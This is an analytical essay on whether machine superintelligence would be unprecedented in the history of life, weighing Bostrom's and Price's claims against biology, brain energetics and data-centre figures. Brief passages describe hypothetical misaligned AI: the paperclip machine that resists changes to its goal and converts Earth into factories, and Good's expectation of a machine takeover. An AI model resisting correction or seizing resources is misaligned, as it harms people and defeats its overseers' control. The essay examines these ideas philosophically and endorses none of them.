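# Would Machine Superintelligence Be Something New in the History of Life? The Claims of Nick Bostrom and Huw Price, and the Objections

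## What Bostrom and Price claim, and what counts as new in kind

Machine superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intellect that would vastly outperform the best human minds in practically every field. Writers on computing have discussed it since the 1950s, mostly as a future technology that could be dangerous. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Huw Price make a larger claim for it. Bostrom argues that superintelligence would be more than another tool that adds a little to what humans can do. Price describes its arrival as the point at which intelligence escapes the constraints of biology. Some readers take both to mean that nothing of the kind has happened in the biosphere (all life on Earth, together with the parts of the planet it inhabits and alters) in nearly four billion years.

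Testing the claim that machine superintelligence would be something new in the history of life requires first establishing what Bostrom and Price wrote, which is narrower than the grand version of the claim, and what counts as new. A tree taller than any before it differs only in degree, because it has more of something trees already had. The first tree differed in kind from earlier plants because it had a feature they lacked. Minds are harder to classify than trees, and even biologists who specialise in novelty disagree about where to draw the line.

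### Two philosophers and five texts

Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and directed it for years. He set out his view in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a six-page paper that he called a cartoonish sketch of a few ideas. In 2009 the website Edge asked its contributors what would change everything. Bostrom answered "superintelligence" and argued for it in about a page (*Superintelligence*, 2009). His book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in July 2014. The summary on the Oxford Martin School's page for the book begins with the idea that humans owe their dominant position to cleverer brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws.

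Price was Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge when he took up the subject. His New York Times essay *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013) begins in a taxi he shared with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price had not seen a strong case for being quite so pessimistic, but he took the worry seriously enough to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. In a shorter essay for the magazine Aeon, *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene* (2016), Price uses "Machinocene" to mean a coming era in which machines matter as much as humans do now.

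The idea is older than either man's work on it. Price quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing said that thinking machines, once started, would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, a former colleague of Turing's, pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than humans at all such activities could design even better machines. Good called the result, in which each improvement speeds the next, an intelligence explosion. He also called the first such machine the last invention that man need ever make. The New Statesman names the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler as a forerunner, because he predicted that machines would take over from their makers. It also reports that by 1998 Good no longer thought such machines would help humanity survive. He expected extinction, and thought that international competition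 made a takeover impossible to prevent.

### Bostrom's definition, and what it leaves out

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition sets a level of performance but doesn't require a particular material, so a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured cortical tissue. His 2009 answer expresses the same idea in slightly different words ("every significant cognitive domain").

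Bostrom then excludes two kinds of possible existing examples of superintelligence. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not qualify because it was clever only at chess, and even there it was not vastly better than the best humans. Corporations and the scientific community are harder to exclude because they manage intellectual feats that no individual could. Bostrom's main reason for excluding them is that they are not integrated enough to count as intellects. He adds that they do much worse than one person in many fields, and gives the example that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

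The condition about integration, which comes from the word "intellect" and not from the part of the definition about performance, matters for the question of precedent. Ant colonies and bacterial communities also solve problems that none of their members could solve alone. If some of these groups counted as intellects, a machine superintelligence might have old precedents. Bostrom does not say how much integration is enough, and his conversation test is a rough guide, since it seems to measure speed of reply at least as much as unity. A fast, well-coordinated organisation might pass it. By 2014 he had loosened the condition. Chapter 3 of the book, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* covers, describes different ways an intelligence can be super, including as a collective of many smaller intellects. A group's looseness then no longer disqualifies it automatically, so the case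 for excluding present-day firms and sciences has to rest mostly on their not being good enough at enough things.

Price's claim, unlike Bostrom's, is about where intelligence resides and what limits it, and it sets no particular threshold of performance. A system could therefore fit one claim without fitting the other. A vat of cultured neurons that outthought everyone alive would be a superintelligence on Bostrom's definition, but it would still be biological, even though it was outside the skull. A silicon machine as intelligent as an average adult would be outside biology but fall well short of Bostrom's standard. In practice both men have in mind non-biological machines that go far past the human level, so the difference is seldom apparent. But an argument that establishes one claim does not automatically establish the other.

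### Eight unusual features

In the 2003 paper Bostrom lists eight "unusual aspects" of creating a superintelligence:

- It may be the last invention that humans ever need to make.
- Its arrival would speed up technological progress in all other fields.
- It would lead to more advanced superintelligence, through better hardware and through changes to its own source code.
- Artificial minds are easy to copy, at almost no cost once the hardware exists.
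- It may emerge suddenly, perhaps within days of machines reaching roughly the human level.
- It could be an autonomous agent, with its own initiative and its own plans.
- It need not have humanlike motives.
- It may not have a humanlike psyche, and could make mistakes that no human would make.

Bostrom's claims vary in strength. He flatly predicts that technology in general will speed up and that superintelligence will lead to more advanced superintelligence. He says only that its emergence "may" be sudden and that its motives "need not" be human. Claims about what is possible are easy to make and hard to refute. Building an AI with thoroughly humanlike motives would not show that every AI must have them. The paper's example of an AI without such motives is a machine whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal.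 Bostrom's claim about motives holds if such a machine is possible, even if it would not be typical.

The list strongly supports the view that superintelligence would differ in kind from other inventions, since no steam engine or vaccine makes plans and no plough designs a better plough. But a fair number of the listed traits seem to exist already in living things. Bacteria copy themselves in great numbers using few resources, a hunting animal acts on its own initiative, and an octopus has neither human motives nor a human psyche. A smaller set of traits has no obvious counterpart in nature, such as the ability to deliberately rewrite one's own design, or to produce copies that start out, as Bostrom put it in 2009, with all the knowledge their predecessors had accumulated.

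So the comparison class does much of the work here.

### New compared with what?

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom compares superintelligence with other technologies. He introduces the eight features to show that it is "not just another technology", and he concludes that nobody should forecast it by extrapolating from earlier technological breakthroughs. In the same sentence, he also warns against assuming that artificial intellects would resemble "human or other animal minds". This is the only place in the paper where he compares the machines with the minds of other species, and he does not develop the comparison.

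Price mostly compares superintelligence with events in human history. His best-known phrase, about intelligence escaping the constraints of biology, comes from a sentence about "one of the most significant moments in our entire history", where "our" refers to humans. He says such machines would change the one thing that has made life "business as usual" for as long as there have been people, the roughly constant level and shape of human intelligence. The argument for this rests on three propositions, about how accidental that intelligence is, how much humans depend on it, and how technology might get round its limits. In the 2016 essay, Price borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's phrase "the biggest event in human history". He also asks what is new about machine intelligence, given that people have speculated about it for generations. His answer covers only recent decades, in which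 researchers have come to understand the mechanisms of intelligence better and AI has become useful enough to attract huge investment.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for around 300,000 years, less than one ten-thousandth of the time since life began. So an event with no precedent in human history could still have several precedents in the history of life.

Some passages do go beyond human history. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that biological human brains might cease to be "the predominant nexus of Earthly intelligence", a claim about the planet and what lives on it. Price starts from human intelligence as a product of mutation and selection, and measures it by how much better humans control their environment than any other species does. His word "Machinocene" echoes "Anthropocene", the name for the present age in which humans are transforming the planet. The echo suggests geological time, although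 he makes no argument about geology. He also cites Rees for the view that choices made in this century could affect the galaxy.

According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would similarly come to depend on a machine superintelligence. This analogy is Bostrom's closest link to the history of life, but it makes superintelligence harder to call unprecedented. The analogy works only to the extent that something similar has already happened, when a cleverer animal appeared and the prospects of other animals came to depend on it. Bostrom can answer that the two cases have similar outcomes but differ in nearly everything else. That seems right, but it concedes that the outcome has a precedent.

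Some readers have stated the evolutionary claim more strongly than Bostrom and Price do. The New Yorker's profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes the system that Bostrom fears, in the journalist's words rather than his, as effectively "a new kind of life", and his fears as evolutionary ones about a smarter competitor. The most explicit evolutionary reading comes from a critic, the biologist Predrag Slijepcevic of Brunel University London. In *The Astrobiological Cat* (2019), he contrasts the 3.8 billion years that evolution took to produce humanity with the short time that humans have needed to make intelligent machines. He credits Bostrom's book with the argument that "we beat evolution" and that the machines will likewise beat us, and places Price's Machinocene alongside it. Framing the claim as one about the entire history of life suits Slijepcevic's objection, because he thinks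 that intelligence is present in all of life. Slijepcevic (2020) calls cognition a biological universal.

"Unprecedented in the history of the biosphere" is a reconstruction, and it is closer to what Price wrote than to what Bostrom wrote. Neither "biosphere" nor "unprecedented" appears in Bostrom's 2003 paper, in his Edge answer or in Price's two essays. Still, the larger claim follows from Price's words. If intelligence is about to escape the constraints of biology, then it has been under those constraints everywhere on Earth throughout the history of life, whether or not Price was thinking of that history. Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would be unlike other technologies implies nothing about organisms. To reach the larger claim from his work, one must add the premise that no organism ever had the features on his list, which he does not argue.

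This reconstruction is worth testing as long as it isn't trivially true. If "new" meant only "not biological", the first plastic bottle would also qualify, since no living thing had ever produced one before. Price's claim is interesting because he thinks biology has limited intelligence, so that escaping those limits would change what intelligence can do.

### What biologists mean by new

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals, great as it is, "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". Someone who accepts this might argue that the difference between humans and a superintelligence may also be one of degree. By contrast, *Rise of artificial general intelligence*, an overview of the field's risks and opportunities, attributes human superiority over chimpanzees to a qualitative difference in the brain, and uses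 the comparison to convey the power of a superintelligence.

If Darwin was right, a difference of degree was enough to put the gorillas' fate in human hands. So a sceptic who shows that superintelligence would differ from human intelligence only in degree has not shown that humans would stay in charge.

Darwin's remark also leaves open where a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind. Biologists who study the origin of new body parts have tried to define that boundary. One common definition comes from a 1991 paper by Gerd Müller and Günter Wagner. To count as a morphological novelty, a structure must be neither homologous to anything in the ancestral species nor homonomous to another part of the same body. Two structures are homologous when both descend from the same structure in a common ancestor, as a bat's wing and a human arm do. A bat's wing, considered as a forelimb, is therefore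 a modified version of an old part. Homonomous structures, as the blog post *Notes on novelty 3* explains, are repeats within one body. Vertebrae are a standard example, so a snake with more vertebrae than its ancestors doesn't have a novelty. The definition thus excludes structures made by modifying or repeating existing parts.

The palaeobiologist Douglas Erwin uses feathers to distinguish a new character from a new state of an old one. In *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* (2017), he writes that the feather was a new character, while the many sorts of feather on modern birds are alternative states of it, much as one gene can have many variants. Applied to minds, the distinction sharpens the question about degree and kind. Would superintelligence be a new character, as the first feather was, or an extreme state of a character that already exists?

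Müller and Wagner's 1991 definition cannot settle that question, because it depends on ancestry. A computer has no ancestral species, and no part of it descends from a part of an animal. By the letter of the definition, everything in it is new, but that is also true of any other machine, such as a toaster. An emulation of a human brain, which Bostrom described in 2009 as the extreme of biological imitation, would reproduce the brain's neurons and connections one by one. If copying counts as a form of descent, nothing in the emulation's structure would be new. That is an odd result, given that such an emulation would run outside the skull and could be copied at will. Müller and Wagner were writing about anatomy, so this is not a fault in their work.

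There are other definitions of novelty, but *Another Story of O* (2026), a paper on the origin of the ovule in plants, reports that the field still has no widely accepted one. Some biologists look for a new function, such as vision or flight, and others for a new body part. Definitions by function are easier to apply to machines, and they suit Price, who advises people stuck on the word "intelligence" to think about what it does instead of what it is. Behaviour raises a similar difficulty. Brown (2014), in *Identifying Behavioral Novelty*, doubts that a test based on structural similarity can easily be applied to animal behaviour, though biologists have long used behavioural differences between species to reconstruct family trees.

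Even if biologists agreed on a definition of novelty, the line between a difference in kind and a difference in degree would stay blurred. Brigandt and Love (2012), in *Conceptualizing evolutionary novelty*, note that the two lie on a continuum and that different biologists draw the line where they see fit. The same trait can be a novelty on one definition and not on another. Biologists face this problem even with turtles and flowers, for which they have specimens and fossils, so a firm verdict on a machine nobody has built would be surprising.

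Whether something counts as new also depends on the level at which it is described, as *Levels of biological organization and the origin of novelty* argues for organisms. A machine may be unlike anything alive when described as a circuit, but many living things also fit the description of a system that adjusts its behaviour in response to results. The paper also warns that a feature can seem new only because biologists lack detailed information about its counterpart in related groups, and suggests that the turtle's shell may be such a case. This warning applies to Bostrom and Price too, because how new machine intelligence looks depends partly on how much one knows about the intelligence of other living things.

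Biologists also disagree about how novelties arise. *Phenotypic Novelty in EvoDevo* frames the question as whether qualitative changes always build up from small quantitative ones, or whether some appear suddenly through a different mechanism. "Discontinuity" can mean a break in kind or a break in the rate of change, and a new kind of thing can arrive slowly. Bostrom allows for this when he calls the transition to superintelligence pivotal whether it turns out abrupt or gradual. Evidence that AI is improving step by step would therefore count against a break in rate but have little bearing on whether there is a break in kind.

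### Novelty and innovation

Erwin's distinction between novelty and innovation is perhaps the most useful one here. He adapts it from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who separated invention from innovation. For Erwin, a novelty is a new character, and an innovation is a novelty with consequences. An innovation has happened when removing a group of organisms from its ecological network would noticeably change how the network is structured or how it works.

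Grasses show how long a new kind of organism can exist before it becomes ecologically important. They originated and split into their main lineages at least 25 million years before grasslands spread. Sediments from the time when grasses had next to no ecological importance contain phytoliths, tiny silica bodies of a kind that only grasses make. When grasslands later spread, grazing animals came with them. By contrast, Erwin counts the eukaryotic cell, the complex cell that makes up all plants and animals, as an extreme case of novelty because its origin produced a new sort of evolutionary individual. Biologists class that event among the major transitions in evolution.

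Erwin's recent book, *The Origins of the New*, extends the framework beyond organisms to language, culture and technology, as the Santa Fe Institute's review *How novelty arrives* describes. When asked about AI in a 2026 Nautilus interview, *Where Does Novelty Come From?*, he said that replacing programmers and changing how people search the web did not strike him as truly novel. Some aspects of AI did, because they seemed to open up possibilities that nobody could have anticipated and to let people do things they could not do before, rather than do old things faster. He added that he did not understand enough about AI to know whether this is really true. An expert on novelty who has thought about technology, and who applies a demanding standard, therefore considers the question open.

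Erwin's framework is also of limited use for forecasting. He uses the term "potentiation" for the small early changes that make a later novelty possible. Complex animals, for example, control many of their genes with switches that lie far away along the DNA. Sponges and jellyfish have had such switches for 600 million years without making use of them. When asked whether anyone could recognise such changes before the novelty arrives, Erwin said no. Bostrom and Price are making predictions, so they lack the knowledge of outcomes that palaeontologists use to sort novelties from innovations.

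The phrase "something new in the history of life" tends to hide two cases in which novelty and importance don't go together. A superintelligence could be truly new and stay unimportant, like the early grasses, if for instance it never left a sealed laboratory. It could also transform the living world even if every one of its features were only more of what brains already had. Bostrom's list of eight combines features of the machine, such as easy copying and unfamiliar motives, with effects, such as the last human invention and the general acceleration of technology.

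### Four respects in which a thing may be new

It helps, then, to ask about superintelligence in four respects, since it might be new in one and quite ordinary in another.

Bostrom says an artificial neuron is a million times faster than a living one, but even that large a difference in speed is a difference of degree. He expects more from better architectures and learning algorithms, whose advantages he calls "qualitative", using the quotation marks himself. A better architecture might only produce the same results sooner, so the word doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would have a new kind of capacity. If a machine solved a problem that no living mind could solve, however long it had, that would be stronger evidence.

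A thing can also be new in the way it changes, which is separate from how fast it changes. Populations of organisms change by natural selection when heritable variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce. Humans also change through culture, which passes on what people learn. A machine that edited its own source code and passed the result to a thousand copies would seem to change in a third way, although it should be compared with plant breeding and schooling, which are also deliberate attempts to improve on an inheritance.

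Bostrom's machines look strangest in where their goals come from. Animals want food and safety because ancestors that wanted them left more offspring. Bostrom says that humans have a complicated evolved ecology of competing drives and often no identifiable top goal. A superintelligence would start with whatever motivation its designers specified, even making paperclips. Sheepdogs are a partial precedent, since breeders gave them the urge to herd for the breeders' own purposes. But the breeders worked on drives that wolves already had, a restriction that designers of machines don't face.

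Finally, a superintelligence might be new in its effect on other life, which is what Erwin's notion of innovation measures. Bacteria put the oxygen into the atmosphere, as Slijepcevic notes, and grasses, which do not think, remade whole landscapes. To match them, a superintelligence would have to alter the living world on a planetary scale, and even then it would be only the latest in a series. Its effect would be new in kind only if no organism had ever had one like it. The 2003 paper describes a possible example, a paperclip machine that converts first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into factories.

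## Intelligence without the limits of a biological brain

Price reaches the idea of intelligence escaping the constraints of biology through an argument about engineering. He treats the human brain as evolution's solution to an optimisation problem with very tight limits on time, energy, raw materials and starting point. The brain had to fit through a mother's pelvis, survive inside an animal that moves through dangerous places, and run on what that animal could eat. Mutation and selection also had to produce it within some tens of millions of years, starting from whatever our ancestors had.

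Price condenses his case into three propositions:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are highly contingent. They result from biological constraints and accidents, and could have been otherwise.
2. That intelligence is still essential to humans. It is more or less who they are, and it accounts for their success.
3. Technology is likely to provide a way round the constraints, either by altering human minds or by producing machines with comparable abilities.

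He compares human intelligence to Mount Fuji. People have lived on this peak for hundreds of generations, and its height and shape have not changed much. Technology might now reshape the mountain or raise higher ones beside it.

The claim about novelty depends on the first and third propositions. The second explains why humans should care, and whether intelligence accounts for human success is a separate dispute. The first and third matter only if the constraints hold intelligence back, and the limits Price lists differ a good deal in how much they do so.

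### The birth canal

The birth canal, which Price mentions in both of his essays, is probably his weakest example. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn coined the term "obstetrical dilemma" for the conflict between the wide birth canal needed to deliver a large-headed baby and the compact pelvis needed to walk upright. He suggested that humans partly solved it by giving birth while the baby's brain was still immature. According to *Take it to the limit* (Cordey, Webb and Haeusler, 2023), a human newborn's brain is 28% of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates.

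The birth canal limits the size of a newborn's head, but it limits adult brain size only indirectly, because nearly three quarters of the brain's growth happens after birth. A lineage could evolve a larger adult brain by growing more of it after birth, though its young would then be helpless for longer.

Researchers also disagree about whether the pelvis is why human babies are born so undeveloped. The main rival explanation is that labour begins when the fetus needs more energy than its mother's metabolism can sustain, a ceiling of about 2.1 times her resting rate. Cordey and colleagues found that this figure came from a single study of 12 British women. They pooled 12 studies covering 303 women, and in a third of the studies the average was above this ceiling. They concluded that metabolism is not the main limit on the length of pregnancy. The question is still open, since *An evolutionary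 genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy* still treats the mother's metabolism as a constraint alongside the pelvis.

Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, defend a broader version of Washburn's idea. A narrow canal raises the risk of obstructed labour and a wide one raises the risk of pelvic floor disorders, so selection acts against both, whatever the effect on walking. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, measured the fit between newborn heads and birth canals across the primates. Humans have the tightest fit of any living ape, but bushbabies and squirrel monkeys have tighter ones, and a newborn squirrel monkey's head is larger than the canal. A tight fit therefore does not show that a species is as intelligent as its anatomy allows.

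The birth canal also constrains only one branch of life. Octopuses and crows hatch from eggs, and sperm whales have brains about five times the size of a human's. If the birth canal were the main obstacle to greater intelligence, other animals would have got around it long ago.

### Energy, signal speed and inherited anatomy

Energy is a better example because every nervous system needs it. Price's 2013 figure of about 1,000 calories a day is too high for the brain alone. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, which is also the figure in Price's later essay. At that rate, the brain still uses a fifth or more of the body's energy while making up about 2% of its mass.

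A brain's energy use depends mainly on how many neurons it has. According to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, the two rise in proportion, so the human brain needs a lot of energy because it has so many neurons. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* reports that the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, the highest number on record for a mammal. Elephants and whales have bigger brains but fewer cortical neurons. An animal with many more neurons would have to find enough extra food every day to supply them.

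Signals in the brain are slow, and speeding them up takes a lot of energy. The uninsulated nerve fibres in grey matter have to be four times as thick to carry a signal twice as fast, and *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* estimates that this would quadruple the energy grey matter uses, other things being equal. Slow signals also restrict how many neurons can work closely together. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* calculates that if messages must arrive within about a millisecond, a fully interconnected group can be no larger than roughly a cortical column, a narrow cylinder of tissue running through the cortex, so a larger brain can't simply be a larger version of the same network. *How axon and dendrite branching are guided* suggests that the longer delays in big animals may be one reason their brains divide into specialised regions.

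Price's last constraint is that evolution has to modify existing anatomy, and each intermediate form must survive and reproduce. Carl Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) gives several reasons why this is an inefficient way to produce intelligence. A lineage can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a very different design would be much better. Larger brains require more food and delay maturity, and animals that tend to die young have little time to benefit from learning. Much of selection also acts on other contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites.

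Together these points make it unlikely that the human brain is the best possible thinking device, which supports Price's first proposition. They do not show how much better a device could be.

### Bostrom's hardware figures

Bostrom's 2014 book compares the brain with digital hardware point by point. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage, and the table gives the main figures.

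| | Human brain | Digital machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of basic elements | Neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second | Microprocessors run at about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of internal signals | At most 120 metres a second | 300 million metres a second over optical links |
| Number of elements | Just under 100 billion neurons, which must fit in a skull | Can fill a warehouse or more |
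| Memory | Four or five items in working memory; on one estimate, a billion bits in long-term storage | Far larger working memory possible; even a cheap phone stores about a hundred times as many bits |
| Reliability | Noisy neurons; tires within hours and decays within decades | More reliable transistors; no fatigue |

Bostrom uses signal speed to calculate how large a mind could be if a message had to travel between any two parts and back in under 10 milliseconds. A biological brain would have to be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, whereas an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet. But 0.11 cubic metres is about eighty times the volume of a human brain, so the fastest nerve fibres would allow much bigger brains than ours. The slower local wiring is probably the tighter limit on brain size.

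Bostrom also lists advantages in software. Some, such as easy copying, concern how machines multiply and change. Another is that a designer could give a machine dedicated machinery for programming and engineering. People have dedicated neural machinery for seeing and for using language, but have to program and engineer with what he calls clunky general-purpose cognition.

People most often misread the first figure in the table. A processor's cycle is ten million times shorter than a neuron's, but a machine would not necessarily think ten million times faster, because a neuron combines signals from thousands of others, while a processor may only add two numbers in one cycle. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating one neuron in real time takes about 1,000 operations a second for a very simple model and 1.2 million for an electrically realistic one. At one operation per cycle, a 2-gigahertz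 processor could simulate two million of the simple neurons in real time, or fewer than two thousand of the realistic ones.

The brain makes up for slow neurons by using many at once. As Bostrom notes, anything a person does in under a second, such as recognising a face, can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence. A fast processor helps most with work that can't be done in parallel because each step needs the result of the one before. How much faster a machine would think overall depends on how much of thinking has to be done in sequence, and on how good the machine's algorithms are.

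### A data centre's power in brains

The research group Epoch AI tracks AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the electrical capacity for its computing hardware. At 20 watts per brain, that is as much power as about 52 million brains use, or roughly one brain for each person in South Korea. Colossus 2, in second place with about 946 megawatts, matches the power use of about 47 million brains.

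These numbers are rough. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which puts New Carlisle between 37 and 73 million brains, and a site doesn't always run at full capacity. The comparison also leaves out what each system needs to keep running. A brain needs a body, and the two together use about 100 watts. A data centre needs cooling and other equipment, and Epoch AI usually adds about 20% for these at Amazon's sites. With both included, New Carlisle uses as much power as about 12 million people.

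A machine's builders can supply it with far more energy than any animal could eat, so in that sense the energy limit on brains does not apply to machines. But dividing a machine's power use by a brain's only compares how much energy they consume. The ratio would be the same if the machine used its gigawatt of electricity badly.

Comparing power use settles little, because estimates of the computation needed to emulate a human brain vary so widely. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have the computing capacity of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by July 2026. One H100 can do roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so the site could do about 10^21. Kaj Sotala, in a paper on the advantages of digital minds, cites an estimate that emulating a human brain would take between 10^18 and 10^25 operations a second. Colossus 2 could therefore run about a thousand brains in real time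 if the lowest figure is right, but only about one ten-thousandth of a brain if the highest is. An AI that did not imitate the brain might need much less computation, but nobody knows how much less.

Operators can divide a data centre among many tasks and users, so it is not a single mind. The brains of South Korea's people also use about a gigawatt in total, but nobody calls them a superintelligence. A single, well-integrated thinker using that much power would be new, but electricity alone doesn't produce one.

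### Price's replies to sceptics

Price expected most objections to be to his third proposition. In 2013 some sceptics pointed to AI's poor record, but that objection has since lost nearly all its force. Others said the claim was too unclear to assess. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book, calls it an embarrassing fact that nobody understands what "intelligence" means.

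In reply, Price judges intelligence by what it does, above all by control of the environment, and asks whether machines could do better at that than humans. He gives the same answer to people who think computers will never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. An automated furniture factory might increase its output by taking resources that humans need to survive, and it would be just as dangerous without a sense of the sublime.

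This is a good argument that machine superintelligence would be dangerous, but a weaker one that it would be new. Bacteria altered the whole atmosphere, so if any large effect on the environment counts as control, machines would not be the first to surpass humans at it. Price presumably means flexible, deliberate control. But then he has to explain what flexibility and deliberation are, which brings back much of what he hoped to avoid by dropping the word "intelligence".

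Price also challenges anyone who thinks machines will stop short of the human level to say how far they could get. If machines could match our fish ancestors, or the early mammals, the sceptic has to name the next thing biology did that no non-biological machine could do. He says he has no idea what it could be.

A sceptic might set the limit on what machines can do lower than Price expects. A fish finds its own food, heals its own wounds and produces more fish, and no machine yet does all of that without human help. Price could answer that a machine might control the world without being able to do those things, as long as it could get people or other machines to do them. A different sceptic might accept that every step is possible but think that some will take engineers centuries. Price's challenge is not an objection to this view, because it concerns only what is possible for machines.

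He also argues to that sceptic that, however biology produced human intelligence, we can study its methods, mostly in "the glop inside our skulls". Anyone who understood them would know, at least in principle, how to reproduce them artificially. He concedes that biology might have hit a fundamental maximum, or that we might be unable to work out how the brain does it for the foreseeable future, but he asks whether his readers would bet their grandchildren on either. Not wanting to take that bet is a good reason for precautions, but it doesn't make the third proposition any more likely to be true.

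### Does the evolution of intelligence show that it is easy?

Price's appeal to biology resembles a common argument that AI is feasible, which holds that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to do the same before long. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both made versions of this argument. Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

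Shulman and Bostrom point out a gap in this argument. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or, by extraordinary luck, on only one in 10^1000, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to ask the question. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts this with sonar. The existence of bats is evidence that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve, since we would not otherwise expect to find it on Earth, but our own existence gives no similar evidence about intelligence.

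Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and the answer affects how serious the gap is. One approach, the self-indication assumption, favours theories on which there are many observers. If a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand come into existence, someone who knows only that they exist should think a thousand is a hundred times more likely than ten. There would be vastly more observers if intelligence were easy to evolve than if it were hard, so on this approach it is almost certainly not that hard to evolve. But this conclusion depends very little on evidence from biology. The assumption also implies that if there is any chance of infinitely many observers like us, there certainly are infinitely many.

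The other approach, the self-sampling assumption, says that people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of some relevant kind. On this approach, people can learn little about how hard intelligence is to evolve from the fact that humans have it. More useful evidence comes from developments that were not necessary for humans to exist. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use independently of humans, since their last common ancestor was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows also evolved similar abilities independently, and one named Betty bent a wire into a hook, without training, to retrieve a bucket of food.

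So the step from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals was probably not a freak event. But all these animals inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once, and that may have been the hard part. None of them reached human-level intelligence, and octopus and crow brains might work in ways that do not scale up, much as a chess program can't easily be adapted to do anything else.

The timing of our evolution is further evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. If people have an hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and only the successes are reported, the hard locks in those reports all take about the same time, however hard they are. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next. Earth may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion years or so. If evolution had needed seven very unlikely steps to produce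 intelligence, it would have finished this early on only 21% of the planets where it succeeded, and on even fewer if it had needed more steps. The same reasoning suggests that at most one such step has happened since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated, about 6 million years ago.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites their analysis as a reason to examine even popular feasibility arguments carefully.

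Shulman and Bostrom also asked whether engineers could rerun evolution on a computer. They estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. Colossus 2 performs about 10^21, ten orders of magnitude below the low estimate. More efficient methods could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they found no good basis for choosing between these figures.

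The selection effect weakens Price's appeal to inspection less than it weakens the arguments of Chalmers and Moravec. He needs only one working brain to study, and plenty exist, however lucky their evolution was. The effect does weaken confidence that the mechanisms behind the brain's intelligence are simple enough to find soon. And if human intelligence took enormous luck to evolve, it is as contingent as his first proposition says, but engineers may find it harder to reach by another route. He can ease this tension by saying that the level and shape of human intelligence are accidental, but that intelligence of some sort may be common.

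### The constraints that machines have

Electricity supply and cooling limit machines, although the size of the human pelvis does not. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant, as Quartz (2026) notes, and the city of San Diego uses less than that on average. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the developers of the largest proposed AI campuses intend to build their own power supplies, separate from the grid. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat that the operators must remove. Epoch AI can sometimes estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

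Chips are another limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Today's AI systems also still depend on human brains, because they learn largely from text and images that people produced.

It would therefore be more accurate to say that intelligence exchanges one set of constraints for another. Price partly acknowledges this when he introduces his third observation by describing machines "operating under entirely different constraints in many respects"; "escapes" is his more dramatic summary.

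The exchange could still matter a great deal, because people can change the new constraints much faster. Price describes the human brain as essentially constant for many thousands of years. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The difference may be one of kind as well as speed, since no animal has ever been able to give itself a bigger brain. Writing is a partial precedent, because it let people store far more than they could remember, but readers still had to think with the same 20-watt brain.

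For now, though, machines cannot relax their own constraints without people. Humans mine the metals, make the chips and run the power stations, so even the largest data centre depends on the work of many biological brains. A machine intelligence would be free of biological limits in Price's full sense only once it could run that whole supply chain by itself.

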